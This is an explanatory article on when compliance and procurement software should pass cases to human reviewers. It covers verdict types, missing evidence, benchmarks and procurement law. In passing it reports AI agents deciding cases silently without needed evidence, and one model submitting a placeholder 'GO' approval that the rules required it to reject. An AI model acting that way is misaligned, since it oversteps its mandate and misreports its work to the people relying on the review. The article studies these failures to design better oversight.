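# Escalating automated compliance and procurement decisions to human reviewers

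## What it means to pass an automated decision to a person

Governments and companies use software to check purchases, contracts, payments and applications against written rules. The software can settle many of these cases alone, but it hands others to a person because it cannot tell whether the case meets a rule or has no authority to act on the answer. This handover is usually called escalation. The practice is much older than current AI. OASIS's *Web Services* (2010), an industry standards body's specification for building human decisions into business software (WS-HumanTask for short), gives the example of a mortgage application that needs manual approval above a set amount. The software that escalates a case can now be a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026)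 tested such an agent on ordering stock for supermarkets. Orders above $10,000 needed a manager's approval, so an order for $45,000 went to the supply chain manager, who approved it.

### One purchase with three problems

A hypothetical city wants to buy a hosted records system, which is software that the supplier runs on its own machines, for $180,000. A clerk submits a file with the quotation, the main contract, an annex on backups and whatever certificates the supplier sent. Compliance software then tests the file against the city's policy, meaning the written rules, laws and contract terms that the purchase must satisfy. Each automated test of the purchase against one rule is called a check, and its result, such as satisfied, failed or inconclusive, is called a verdict. Most of the checks come back satisfied, but three problems remain.

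The price check is the simplest. City departments may buy without competition only up to $150,000, so the $180,000 purchase fails. Nobody disputes the facts, and more documents would not change the result. The department can run a competition, drop the purchase, or seek an exception, which is permission to proceed even though the purchase does not meet the rule. Only someone with the authority to grant exceptions can approve one.

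The file also holds no current security certificate. The supplier may have let it lapse, or may have renewed it and forgotten to send the new one. The file looks the same either way, so the verdict is inconclusive. A more senior official reading the same file would be no better off, so someone has to get the certificate. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) proves that if two cases look identical in all the evidence a reviewer may consult, and no single answer is right for both, then no reviewer, human or machine, can guarantee a right answer in each. In Canale's example, a separate data file changes the supplier's due-diligence status, which changes the correct decision from approval to rework, while the text of the 26 Word documents in the project file stays the same.

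The main contract also requires the data to stay in the country, but the annex allows backups abroad. This is a conflict because both clauses apply to the same backup and lead to incompatible outcomes. The evidence is complete, and an official who can waive a spending limit has no particular authority to choose between two contract clauses. That decision belongs to the policy owner, the person or body with the right to interpret or change a rule. For a contract term this is probably the city's lawyers, who can settle how the city reads the clause, though changing its wording also requires the supplier's agreement. Canale also assigns disputed obligations to the policy owner, and has the engineer record the answer so that a model's output doesn't become policy unnoticed.

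New York City makes similar distinctions when it reviews contracts. Most contracts need clearance from the comptroller, who oversees the city's finances, before they take effect. According to the NYC Comptroller's *Contract Registration*, the office has 30 days to register a contract, return it or object to it. The NYC Comptroller's *Retroactivity Trends in NYC Agency Contracts* explains that the office may return a contract that arrives incomplete or raises questions that staff cannot answer in time. An objection is more serious, and the city charter requires sufficient reason to believe that there is possible corruption.

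### From verdict to reviewer

Escalation means passing a case to a person for decision, and it is separate from the verdict that prompted it. A failed check need not lead to escalation, since the city could instead automatically reject every uncompeted purchase above $150,000 and return the file to the department. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026), which tests language models on 600 scenarios drawn from sources such as accident investigations and emergency-management records, treats complying, refusing and escalating as three separate answers, each with its own kind of error. Unjustified refusal obstructs legitimate work, and needless escalation delays it. When the answers overlap, as when an official refuses a request and also reports it upwards, the benchmark labels the scenario by the main action.

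A routing rule connects the verdict to a person by specifying which cases go to whom, and when. The reviewer is the person who decides an escalated case, and always works within a mandate, the limits of what he or she may decide. The software also has a mandate, usually a narrower one. For example, New York's charter lists three grounds on which the comptroller may decline to register a contract: the money is not available, a required certification is missing, or the city has debarred the vendor. In a decision published by Leagle, a court held that these are the only permitted grounds. On that reading, the comptroller may not refuse to register a contract merely because he or she thinks the city is paying too much.

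The reviewer decides from an evidence bundle, the structured record that comes with the case: the question, the rules, the facts with their sources, and what remains unresolved. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which deals with money-laundering alerts, defines the bundle as the minimal set of items an investigator would want to see to justify a decision. In a procurement example from *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a software agent negotiates a multi-year exclusive contract that exceeds the agent's limit. The procurement director then sees the supplier's offer, the evidence and market research supporting the deal, and the rules that caused the referral. With only an error message, the director would have to start the work again.

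The city therefore needs three bundles, each with a different question. A single "non-compliant" flag on the whole purchase would leave the recipient to find each problem again, including two outside their mandate.

### Rules fixed in advance

Escalation is policy-constrained when written rules, rather than a model's discretion, determine when a case goes to a person, who receives it, what that person may decide, and what happens if nobody answers.

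| Problem | Who receives it | What that person may decide | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price above $150,000 without competition | Procurement director | Grant an exception, order a competition or refuse | After five working days the case moves to a named deputy; the purchase waits |
| No current security certificate | The clerk, who asks the supplier; then the security officer | Accept or reject the proof the supplier sends | The purchase waits, and the department gets a notice |
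| Contradictory clauses on data location | A contracts lawyer for the city | Rule on which clause governs, or require an amendment | The case moves to the head of the legal office; the purchase waits |

The condition for escalating a decision is easiest to write down when it is numerical. In an example from *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a purchase order for 1,500,000 exceeds a threshold of 1,000,000, and the workflow stops until the finance director approves. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) counts approval thresholds and lists of permitted vendors among the rules best suited to automatic enforcement, because software can observe the event beforehand and the criterion is clear-cut. It considers broad requirements, such as fairness, to be poorly suited.

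Leaving the judgement to a model makes it somewhat less reliable, even when the rule is a number. The agent that Bandara and colleagues tested had the $10,000 limit in its instructions and had to reason its way to a decision. Over ten runs with the request worded differently, it made the right decision on the $45,000 order nine times. In the other run, the request was ambiguous, and the model reached the wrong conclusion even though it had retrieved the correct rules and noticed the problem. Ten runs are too few to estimate an error rate, but a simple comparison of 45,000 with 10,000 would not depend on the wording. Bandara and colleagues advise adding a deterministic layer where an application needs certainty. However, one of their three triggers for escalation is the model's own uncertainty about whether an action is allowed, which a numeric threshold cannot replace.

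However, hard-coded rules reduce accuracy when they are applied to the wrong kind of decision. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) packages each policy as a versioned unit that includes its review triggers and its behaviour when evidence is missing, so that human review is a planned outcome and not an error. The paper also tests a fixed-rule controller that can override the model. With the controller, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 100% on 150 tasks about conflicting policies, but fell from 70.7% to 47.3% on 150 risk-classification tasks. "Needs review" was the right answer to every conflict task, so a rule that always escalates conflicts was certain to score 100%. The fall matters more for design because it shows that a blunt rule can overwrite correct answers where a policy calls for a graded judgement.

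Rules for what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond get less attention than they deserve. Under New York's charter, a contract may go ahead 30 days after filing unless the comptroller has objected or has grounds not to register it. Under WS-HumanTask, a missed deadline triggers a notice or moves the task to someone else but leaves its state unchanged, so an unanswered approval request stays open. Either rule can be defensible if somebody chose it and wrote it down, but a default that nobody chose is a problem. In Canale's experiments, one model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, reached the point of forced completion and submitted a placeholder "GO" for a network design that the rules required it to reject. Canale concludes that a timeout or an exhausted budget must lead to a specified failure state, never to a silent approval.

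### Other ways to involve a person

Escalation sends only selected cases to a person, normally before the organisation commits itself. Under universal review, a person checks every case. New York City's comptroller comes close to universal review. The NYC Comptroller's *Annual Analysis of NYC Agency Contracts* reports 20,863 contracts registered in fiscal 2019, or about eighty every working day. Registration took 14.4 days on average in fiscal 2021. Software can reduce the work of universal review without changing who reviews which cases. With *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for checking contracts against company policy, the software drafts an assessment and a legal reviewer verifies and corrects it, even when the contract has nothing wrong with it.

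Sampling after the event means checking a selection of finished decisions. It can reveal how often the software errs, including in cases that no routing rule would have caught, but by then the city has already signed the contract. A random sample also contains mostly ordinary cases, so Canale counts the hours spent on sampled audits as ordinary review, separately from exceptions. New York uses later review for emergency contracts because work such as repairing a burst water main cannot wait 30 days for registration. These contracts skip registration, and the agency must submit them for audit as soon as practicable.

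An appeal starts with the person affected by a decision. A supplier that the city has rejected asks for another decision and presents its own arguments and evidence, and the city's software does not control whether this happens. A decision by a higher official is not necessarily an appeal. New York's mayor can respond to the comptroller's objection to registering a contract and then require registration anyway, but the vendor has no part in that exchange. Appeals also cannot replace escalation, because a supplier that was wrongly approved is unlikely to complain.

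### Three kinds of system that escalate

A rule engine evaluates formal rules against structured facts. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard for access-control rules, allows four results: permit, deny, indeterminate and not applicable. An engine can therefore report some of its failures quite exactly. In wording for an earlier version of the language, discussed in OASIS's *New Issue#83*, a missing fact may produce "indeterminate" if the policy writer marked that fact as required, so someone had to foresee the gap. Conflicts between rules can also go unreported. ACAL lets policy writers choose how rules are combined, and under "deny-overrides" a single denial wins whatever the other rules return. The city's two data clauses would produce a plain denial, with no indication that the annex permits what the contract forbids.

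Statistical classifiers learn from past examples and return a score. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) describes one that matches contract clauses to rules and gives calibrated scores and triage regions instead of a yes or no. Calibrated means that about 80% of the clauses that score 0.8 do comply. A middling score is a reasonable trigger for escalation, but it doesn't identify the cause of the uncertainty. A score of 0.5 could come from a missing certificate, a contradictory annex or merely unusual drafting, so a routing rule cannot use it to choose between the security officer and the lawyer.

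Language-model agents can tell a reviewer which document is missing, which clauses conflict and what question to answer. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a language-model checker marked rules "missing information" mostly where they referred to documents it could not open, which is what a reviewer would want to know. But an agent may not notice the gap. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or muddled key information in coding and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a human. The agents solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had full information, but 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves whether to ask. These figures may not apply to procurement, which differs from coding, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The benefit of exploring probably does carry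 over. When a model could read only the task description and not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%, and detection of contradictions fell least. An agent checking a purchase can likewise see conflicting clauses in the text it is given, but it will find out that a certificate is missing only if it looks for one.

Agents fail to escalate some cases and escalate others needlessly. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) measures a "silent-decision rate", which is how often a system decides a case when a source needed for the conclusion has not responded. On its benchmark of credit cases, the rate was 55.1% for a single pass that ignored which sources had responded, and 6.5% with an added layer for judging and recovery. Sheshanarayana and Magar found that when they split the judgement among three specialist agents, each looking for a different kind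 of risk, the share of cases escalated needlessly rose from 3.79% to 28.27%.

One system can combine these parts, and there is good reason to leave the arithmetic to the rule engine. Canale gave three language models and a rule engine the same formal rules and structured facts for reviews of synthetic projects. The engine met every requirement in all 1,700 of its reviews, while the models did so in 74% to 95% of theirs. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made the right decision every time and failed only on how it quoted its evidence. But the engine received facts that were already structured, whereas in the city's purchase someone or something must first read the annex and record that it lets backups leave the country.

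## Failed, inconclusive and not applicable: the verdicts a check can return

A check that can return only "pass" or "fail" has no correct verdict for the city's missing security certificate. A pass would let the purchase through without proof, and a fail would report a violation that nobody has established.

Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe this problem at the delivery company DoorDash, where they built a system to fill gaps in the product catalogue. One language-model agent proposes a value, such as a battery type, and a second agent judges whether the evidence supports it. Early in development, the judge could answer only pass or fail. Human reviewers confirmed 98.4% of the values it passed. But 87.8% of the disagreements between the judge and the reviewers were over correct values that the judge had failed, though this figure does not measure how often the judge erred.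 The "fail" group included values that the evidence contradicted, values that nothing confirmed, and values on which sources disagreed. Kumar and colleagues then gave each of these its own verdict.

### Rules with an unknown condition

Most rules combine several conditions, so software needs a way to reach a verdict when one of them is unknown. Three-valued logic does this by adding "unknown" to true and false. *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) ranks false lowest, unknown in the middle and true highest. "And" returns the lowest value among the conditions and "or" returns the highest, regardless of the order of the conditions.

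| One condition | Other condition | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | False | Unknown |
| False | False | False | False |

Suppose the city requires a hosting supplier to carry liability insurance and to hold a current security certificate. The file contains proof of insurance but no certificate. The "and" of true and unknown is unknown, because the supplier meets the rule if it holds a current certificate and fails it otherwise. If the rule instead accepted either a certificate or a recent audit by the city's own staff, an audit report in the file would satisfy it, and nobody would need to request the certificate. If the insurance had lapsed, the original rule would be false with or without a certificate, although the department would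 still need the certificate once the supplier had renewed its insurance.

The table sometimes gives "unknown" when the answer is certain. Suppose domestic suppliers need certificate A and foreign suppliers need certificate B. A supplier holds both, but the file does not show where the company is registered. Each half of the rule is unknown, so the whole rule is marked unknown, even though the supplier complies wherever it is registered. A person would see this at once, but software would have to try the rule with each possible value of the missing fact.

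### The four results of XACML

XACML is an established standard for access-control rules, and OASIS describes its newer ACAL draft as essentially XACML 3.0 without the dependence on one file format. The standard is meant for questions such as whether a doctor may open a patient's record, but an engine could evaluate purchasing rules in the same way. XACML 3.0 has the same four results as the draft, and OASIS defines them as follows:

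- **Permit:** the policy allows the request.
- **Deny:** the policy refuses it.
- **Not applicable:** the engine has no policy that applies to the request.
- **Indeterminate:** the engine could not evaluate the request, for example because a fact was missing, the network failed or a formula divided by zero.

Every XACML rule has an effect, either permit or deny, and a condition for that effect. If the condition is false, the rule returns "not applicable" rather than the opposite effect. Ramli and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tries to update the medical record of someone else's patient. The rule that lets doctors write in their own patients' records returns "not applicable", and a separate rule against writing in other patients' records produces the denial. Similarly, a city rule that permits purchases up to $150,000 would return "not applicable" for the $180,000 records system.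 To deny the purchase, the city must also write a rule that refuses larger purchases made without competition.

If no rule in a policy covers a purchase, the check returns "not applicable", and the outcome depends on the software that acts on that result. Deny-biased software stops the purchase unless the result is a permit. Permit-biased software lets it through unless the result is a denial. OASIS also describes a basic version whose behaviour is undefined for both "not applicable" and "indeterminate". Such gaps are hard to find by reading a long policy. In *XACML 3.0 in Answer Set Programming*, Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2012) translate XACML policies into logic programs so that a solver can check whether the policies are complete.

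A missing fact can also produce a "not applicable" result. XACML treats an absent fact as an empty list unless the policy writer has marked it as required. In the part of a rule that selects the cases it covers, a comparison with an empty list is false. A rule written to deny purchases with an expired certificate could therefore return "not applicable" for a file with no certificate, and the result would not show that the certificate was missing. If the writer has marked the expiry date as required, the result is indeterminate, and the engine may list the missing facts. The software can then resubmit the request with those facts. OASIS forbids the engine to list a fact that the request already supplied, so the exchange cannot continue indefinitely.

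XACML also splits "indeterminate" according to the result that might have followed (a denial, a permission, or either), because an error in one rule doesn't always affect the final answer. Suppose one city rule permits a purchase because the money is in the budget, and another would deny it if the supplier were on a list of debarred companies, but the list fails to load. Under deny-overrides, where a single denial overrides any permission, the debarment rule could have reversed the permission, so the combined result is indeterminate. But if the broken rule could only have granted permission, for instance by fast-tracking existing suppliers, the purchase is still permitted. With only one kind of "indeterminate", the engine would have to treat both errors alike, and would either hold up purchases needlessly or approve some that a working check would have stopped.

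Ramli and colleagues express the split as a pair of numbers, the first for denial and the second for permission. A 1 means the result is established, ½ means it remains possible, and 0 means it is absent. A denial is (1, 0) and a permit is (0, 1). The broken debarment rule is (½, 0), the broken fast-track rule is (0, ½), and an error that could have hidden either result is (½, ½). "Not applicable" is (0, 0).

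The engine uses this information only internally and returns just "indeterminate" as its final answer. A city that escalates such cases would benefit from keeping the information, because a reviewer needs to know whether the unfinished check could have blocked the purchase.

### Why a check is inconclusive

More recent systems divide inconclusive verdicts in different ways. *IndustryLLM* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, proposes three verdicts for requirements when buying industrial parts: satisfied, violated and unknown. A requirement is violated if valid evidence contradicts it, satisfied if valid evidence supports it and none contradicts it, and unknown otherwise. Valid evidence must come from an accepted source, cover the product in question and be recent enough. If sources disagree, the highest-ranked source prevails, and if the ranking does not settle the disagreement, the verdict is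 "unknown". An "unknown" verdict can therefore mean that an attribute is missing, a supplier's claim is unverified, a certificate is out of date or a dispute is unresolved. A product qualifies only when every hard requirement is satisfied.

The Alibaba team applies the same principle to buyers' requests. In one real inquiry, a buyer requested bolts measuring "M10*35", which means 35 mm long, but also asked for a length of 50 mm. The model marked the length as unresolved and returned a question about which was right. Choosing either figure would have risked sending bolts that didn't fit.

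The verdict rules are a proposal. The team tested how well its model turns requests into structured fields, but not whether the resulting verdicts on products are correct. On 4,747 requests, the model's output matched the reference answer exactly 14.83% of the time and matched its meaning 36.65% of the time. Careful handling of unknowns is of limited use if the software has extracted the requirement incorrectly.

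A single "unknown" verdict also doesn't show what somebody needs to do next. Kumar and colleagues use "unverified" when nothing contradicts a value but nothing directly confirms it, and "uncertain" when the evidence is ambiguous or disagrees. An unverified value needs another source. Their system sends uncertain values to a human reviewer, with the evidence attached, because someone has to judge the sources already found.

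DoorDash publishes unverified values directly in its catalogue if the agent proposing them reports enough confidence. The rules in *IndustryLLM* would exclude a product for the same lack of confirmation. Neither policy follows from the verdict itself. A wrong battery type in a shopping catalogue usually does little harm, whereas a pump with the wrong seal can leak corrosive liquid. Kumar and colleagues keep verdicts separate from actions so that they can change the publishing policy without redefining the verdicts, which seems right. But their publishing rule makes no exception for allergens, although they warn that allergen errors can be especially serious. They also report that 97.4% of proposed values for electronics and home-improvement products were either passed or unverified. This combined figure doesn't show how many of the published values had no direct confirmation.

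Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, also distinguish a fact that nobody can check with the means available from a check that broke down. Their system inspects the work of AI agents on computing tasks, and each check ends as "holds", "refuted", "unavailable" or "failed". "Refuted" means that the work broke a requirement, while "failed" means that the check crashed, timed out or did not finish properly. If some checks are unavailable and all the others hold, the overall verdict is "partial", and rerunning the unavailable checks would not help. A crashed check leaves the work "unverified", and the software can retry the check.

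Sun and colleagues tested the whole system by having it choose the best of five attempts at each task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had not, it picked a successful one 30 times. A method that used the same model but compared attempts by score did so 24 times. The result supports explicit checks over a general score, but it does not show how much separating crashes from uncheckable facts contributed. The reason for separating them is mainly practical, since retrying is easy and often fixes a crash but never produces a fact that the available sources do not contain.

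### What "failed" can mean

A failed verdict may reflect a real breach, a false alarm caused by bad input, or a breach that an exception covers, even though it sounds more definite than an inconclusive one. The failed verdict in the city's price check reflected a real breach.

Sun and colleagues describe a false alarm in a task that required version 1.36.8 of a software package. The agent had run a command to display the version, but the record of that command was corrupted and held a list of files instead. The checker searched for the version number, did not find it and reported a refutation. When the researchers substituted another model, it did not treat the missing printout as proof that the version was wrong, and it confirmed the requirement from other parts of the record. The system already allowed only conclusive evidence to support a refutation, but this safeguard did not help because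 the original model had treated the missing text as conclusive.

Even with sound input, a checker can raise a false alarm by applying a rule too literally. The benchmark accepted a video-processing program that both models rejected for using a standard component of Python that was not on the task's list of permitted libraries.

Exceptions are central to *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, an October 2026 study of a language-model checker at Erste Bank in Austria. The checker extracted rules from the bank's corporate lending policy, then checked each of 11 real loan applications against 36 of them, for a total of 396 checks.

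| Verdict | Checks | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 | 73.2% | The application meets the rule, or the rule does not apply |
| Policy exception | 41 | 10.4% | The application departs from policy in a way that the bank lists and requires staff to declare |
| Non-compliant | 38 | 9.6% | The rule applies and the application does not meet it |
| Missing information | 25 | 6.3% | The checker lacks information it needs |
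| Manual review required | 2 | 0.5% | The rule needs human judgement |

The 41 exception verdicts may represent fewer than 41 separate exceptions, because several rules could flag the same problem in one application. The "compliant" figure includes rules that did not apply, so it doesn't show how many requirements the applications met. It could also hide errors. Some rules apply only to companies above a certain turnover, and if the checker misread a company's turnover as below that threshold, it would count the rule as compliant. Reporting "not applicable" as a separate verdict, along with the fact that justified it, would make such mistakes easier to spot.

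At the bank, a "policy exception" verdict means that a listed deviation exists, not that anyone has approved it. The city's software should treat the price breach as approved only if it finds an approval that applies to this purchase and amount. Even then, it should keep the failed verdict and attach the approval, because the price still exceeds the limit.

Staff already knew of 13 exceptions in the 11 applications, and the checker found 11 of them. In one of the two misses, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule compliant because the application had already disclosed it, although disclosing a breach doesn't remove it. The other miss concerned covenants, promises a borrower makes in the loan contract, such as keeping certain financial ratios. The application listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine whether they applied to the new one. It raised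 no flag, although it could have recorded this doubt as "missing information" or "manual review required".

A bank expert then helped examine selected findings. Some were real breaches that earlier manual reviews had overlooked. For example, one application lacked an environmental and social risk form that the bank requires from smaller companies, and another had large gaps in its financial analysis. The checker also found exceptions that staff had not marked, such as missing collateral.

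In other findings, the checker wrongly reported breaches and exceptions, and it tended to flag too much rather than too little. The study counts a finding that an industry risk analysis was missing as correct, because the analysis was absent from the documents that the model received. But those documents were not the complete set, so the finding does not show that the bank never carried out the analysis, and "missing information" would have been the safer verdict.

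The study treats false alarms as preferable to missed violations. That is reasonable for a tool that assists reviewers, but the extra work for them depends on how many false alarms there are. The study gives no false-alarm rate because the expert checked only selected findings.

### An expired certificate, an unreachable register and the word "adequate"

Suppose the file in the city's case does contain a security certificate, but it expired in March. If the rule requires the supplier to hold a current certificate, the verdict is inconclusive, because the supplier may have renewed it since. *IndustryLLM* likewise treats an out-of-date certificate as leaving the requirement unknown. If the rule requires the file to contain a current certificate, the check has failed, and it stays failed until someone adds one, even if the supplier already holds it. A program that only compared the expiry date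 with today's date would report a breach under either wording.

The supplier might then send a new certificate that does not appear in the issuer's public register. The evidence now conflicts, which Kumar and colleagues would call uncertain. Asking for the certificate again would not resolve the conflict, so someone has to find out whether the register is out of date or the certificate is not genuine.

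The register might also fail to respond. The check then provides no information about the supplier, and the verdict is inconclusive because of a technical fault. The software should try again later before anyone contacts the supplier. If the city has no access to the register, retrying is pointless and the city needs another source. Sun and colleagues' distinction between "failed" and "unavailable" fits these two situations well. XACML can return "indeterminate" for both, with only an optional status code to explain why. The most harmful mistake would be to record "no reply" as "no certificate found", because a network fault would then count as evidence against the supplier. The check should therefore record whether the register responded.

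If a rule requires "adequate" backup arrangements, the file may describe the backups completely, with every document current and every source available, and still not settle whether they are adequate. More evidence would not help, because the rule doesn't say what counts as adequate. Of the verdicts described here, the bank's "manual review required" fits this case best. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, one of the two rules that triggered that verdict had unclear requirements for capital and cash flow.

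A language model could easily return "satisfied" with a plausible explanation, but the policy owner should decide what the rule means, perhaps by defining "adequate" as daily backups that the supplier can restore within 24 hours. An ordinary check could then return "satisfied" or "failed" whenever the file states the backup frequency and restore time.

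## Missing evidence: ask for it, decide without it, or send the case to a reviewer

The file for the city's records system has no current security certificate, and the right next step depends on why. The supplier may never have earned one, or may have one but forgotten to send it. The certificate may be in a register or shared folder that the software cannot open, or the file may hold only last year's copy.

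| Why the certificate is missing | What would show this | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| It does not exist | The supplier admits it, or the issuer's complete register has no entry | The security officer decides whether to refuse, wait or accept other proof |
| The supplier has not sent it | The register lists it, or the supplier replies with a copy | Ask the supplier, with a deadline |
| The city cannot reach it | An error message, a login page or a refused permission | Try again, then get access or use another source |
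| The copy is out of date | The date on the document | Look for a newer version, then ask the supplier for it |

The software's own records usually show an access error or an expiry date, but if a supplier has not sent a certificate, the software should not guess whether the supplier has one.

An empty search result is weak evidence that a document doesn't exist. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that checks whether AI agents have done what their tasks required. SAURON accepts a claim that something is absent only for the material that was searched. If the complete log of an agent's actions contains no call to a certain tool, the agent did not call it. A quick search with no matches, or a truncated view of a document, proves nothing about the parts it left out. The city can therefore treat a missing entry in the issuer's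 full register as evidence that a document doesn't exist, but not a failed keyword search of badly scanned pages.

Evidence can also go out of date while the city is deciding. A certificate that was valid when the clerk submitted the file may lapse a week before signing. Canale calls for organisations to decide in advance whether a reviewer keeps using the original evidence, repeats the affected checks or reopens the whole review. For a security certificate, repeating that one check on the day of signing is probably enough.

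### Why a closer reading cannot fill the gap

Canale's proof about indistinguishable cases shows when sending an incomplete file to a better reader, such as a stronger model or a more experienced official, cannot work.

For a case x, let I(x) be all the evidence a reader may consult, and let V(x) be the set of answers the rules accept as right. Suppose two cases, x₁ and x₂, have the same evidence, so I(x₁) = I(x₂), but no right answer in common, so V(x₁) and V(x₂) do not overlap. A reader who uses only the permitted evidence cannot tell the cases apart. If the reader always gives the same answer to the same evidence, that answer can be right for at most one of them.

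Answering at random does not let a reader guarantee a right answer in both cases, because the probability of each answer is still the same in both. A guarantee would require a probability of 1 of answering from V(x₁) and a probability of 1 of answering from V(x₂). No answer belongs to both sets, so these probabilities can add up to 1 at most. No reader can therefore promise better than a 50% chance of being right in whichever case goes worse. Tossing a coin achieves that when each case has one right answer.

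The proof rules out a guarantee, but a reader can still be right most of the time. Suppose 95 of every 100 suppliers with no certificate in the file turn out to have one. Software that approves them all is right 95% of the time, but it wrongly approves all five suppliers that the check exists to catch.

In Canale's example, 26 Word documents read the same in both cases, and only a separate data file differs. The organisation can let the reader open the data file to tell the cases apart, or it can accept a justified request for the missing information as a correct answer in both cases. The result is elementary, as Canale says, but it gives organisations a quick test to run before they buy software. For each rule, they can write two cases that need different answers and check whether the permitted sources differ. If the sources are the same, the problem lies in what the reader is allowed to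 see.

### Software that decides anyway

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* measures the silent-decision rate with CACE-Bench, a benchmark run on 23,000 simulated credit cases in seven Latin American jurisdictions. Each case needs several classes of evidence, and for each class the software tries a chain of providers, such as registries, any of which may fail to respond. The correct outcome is escalation when any source needed for the compliance conclusion has not responded. Escalation was correct in 3,582 cases (15.6%).

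The software therefore decided roughly 1,970 of those cases anyway (55.1%) in a single pass, and roughly 230 (6.5%) with the added layer for judging and recovery.

That fall does not show how well a real system would do. All the cases are synthetic, the simulation uses no language model, and the added layer's performance is assumed. The layer detects each first-pass error with probability 0.85 and corrects each detected error with probability 0.92, so it removes about 78% of errors by construction. The false-positive rate on compliance flags fell from 22.5% to 5.0%, almost exactly as those probabilities predict. Silent decisions fell further than the same calculation predicts, so something else in the simulation must also contribute. The paper claims only to show where the failure concentrates.

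The measure is more useful than the numbers because a city can apply it to its own purchases. Once the city's checks record which sources responded, it can count the purchases its software decided without a needed answer. An ordinary accuracy score would miss many of these, because a guess about an unseen certificate is often right.

Developers also have reasons to build software that guesses. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that benchmark scores, product metrics and default settings all reward agents for finishing a task even when they lack the inputs, evidence or authorisation to do so safely. They call this "compliance bias", where "compliance" means doing what is requested, which is nearly the opposite of complying with a rule. If a buyer pays for software by the share of files it closes, the supplier has little reason to make it stop and ask.

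### Asking the supplier first

The software should ask the supplier before sending a case to a reviewer when the supplier probably has the answer and the answer could change the verdict. The missing certificate meets both conditions. A security officer who received the file could do little except send the supplier an email that the software could have sent earlier.

The city's request should name the certificate, the service it must cover and the date on which it must be valid. A supplier told only that its file is incomplete may send another incomplete file. The request should also say when the reply is due and what will happen without one. The software should finish all its checks before it writes, so that the supplier gets one list of gaps instead of a new message every other day. Suppliers' time is easy to forget because it doesn't appear on the city's payroll, but Canale includes it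 in the human work that an automated review requires. A system that saves the city hours by making suppliers search for documents shifts the work to them without reducing it.

The software should not ask the supplier for every piece of missing evidence. If the city's finance system fails to confirm that the money is available, the supplier can't help. If the software could find the current certificate in a public register, it should look there first. If the city has already decided to drop the purchase over its price, it has no reason to ask for a certificate. And if the city suspects that a certificate is forged, the case should go straight to a person, because a routine request for "a clearer copy" could warn the supplier before anyone has spoken to the issuer.

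The supplier may reply with a certificate for a different product, or a letter promising that certification is under way, so the software should run the check again on whatever arrives. If the new evidence still needs a judgement, the software should pass the case to the security officer. The routing rule should also cap the number of requests, because the exchange could otherwise go on for months. Two requests seem plenty for a certificate.

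### What procurement law lets a buyer ask for

When several suppliers compete, asking for missing documents can favour one of them. The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets public buyers ask bidders to supply missing documents, or to complete or clarify what they sent, within an appropriate time. Buyers must treat bidders equally and transparently when they do so, and national law may restrict these requests.

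A recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice limits when a buyer can reject a bid for a missing form. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a digest by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the case, a Portuguese dispute over a waste transport and disposal contract. The winning bidder relied on a wholly owned subsidiary but had not attached the subsidiary's European Single Procurement Document, a standard form that accompanies bids. The court held that a buyer cannot exclude such a bidder solely for that omission, since the bidder may correct it if national law allows and the correction respects equal treatment. Software that automatically rejects every bid with a missing form could therefore put an EU buyer in breach.

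An older ruling limits a buyer's freedom to accept missing evidence late. Local Government Lawyer reports that the court did not let a bidder prove it met the selection criteria with documents it had left out of its bid and submitted after the deadline, because considering them would have unduly favoured that bidder over the others. The judgment interpreted the EU's 2004 directive, but Local Government Lawyer expects its principles to apply equally under the 2014 one.

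These two rulings leave it unclear how a buyer should treat a missing certificate. The court's 2013 judgment in the Manova case offers a workable test. A buyer may request a document that demonstrably existed before the deadline, such as a published balance sheet, unless the tender rules made its omission a ground for exclusion. The outcome therefore depends on whether the supplier forgot to attach its certificate or did not yet have one, which the file cannot show. The date of issue then matters as much as the date of expiry, and the software should extract both.

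National rules also limit how bidders can supply missing evidence. In Belgium, according to Bird & Bird's *Possibilities for subsequent demands*, a bidder may not correct missing documents after submission unless the buyer asks, so a Belgian buyer whose software waits for the supplier to fill the gap will not get the documents. According to CMS's *The Czech Competition Protection Office has published guidelines*, a Czech bidder may add new information about what it is offering, but the offer itself must stay materially the same. Adding a missing description of backups would probably be allowed, but replacing foreign backups with domestic ones might well not be.

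The United States has a different rule for federal sealed bidding, where suppliers submit fixed offers that the buyer opens together. A bid must promise what the invitation requires when it is opened, and the bidder cannot correct that promise afterwards. But the bidder can usually submit evidence that it is able to keep the promise, such as a licence or financial records, at any time before the award. So the same late certificate might be acceptable to a US agency but too late for an EU buyer. The answer also depends on whether the invitation treats the certificate as proof of the supplier's ability or as part of what the supplier offers to deliver. State and local governments have their own rules, so the city's lawyers would need to write its request procedure into the routing rules before the software sends anything.

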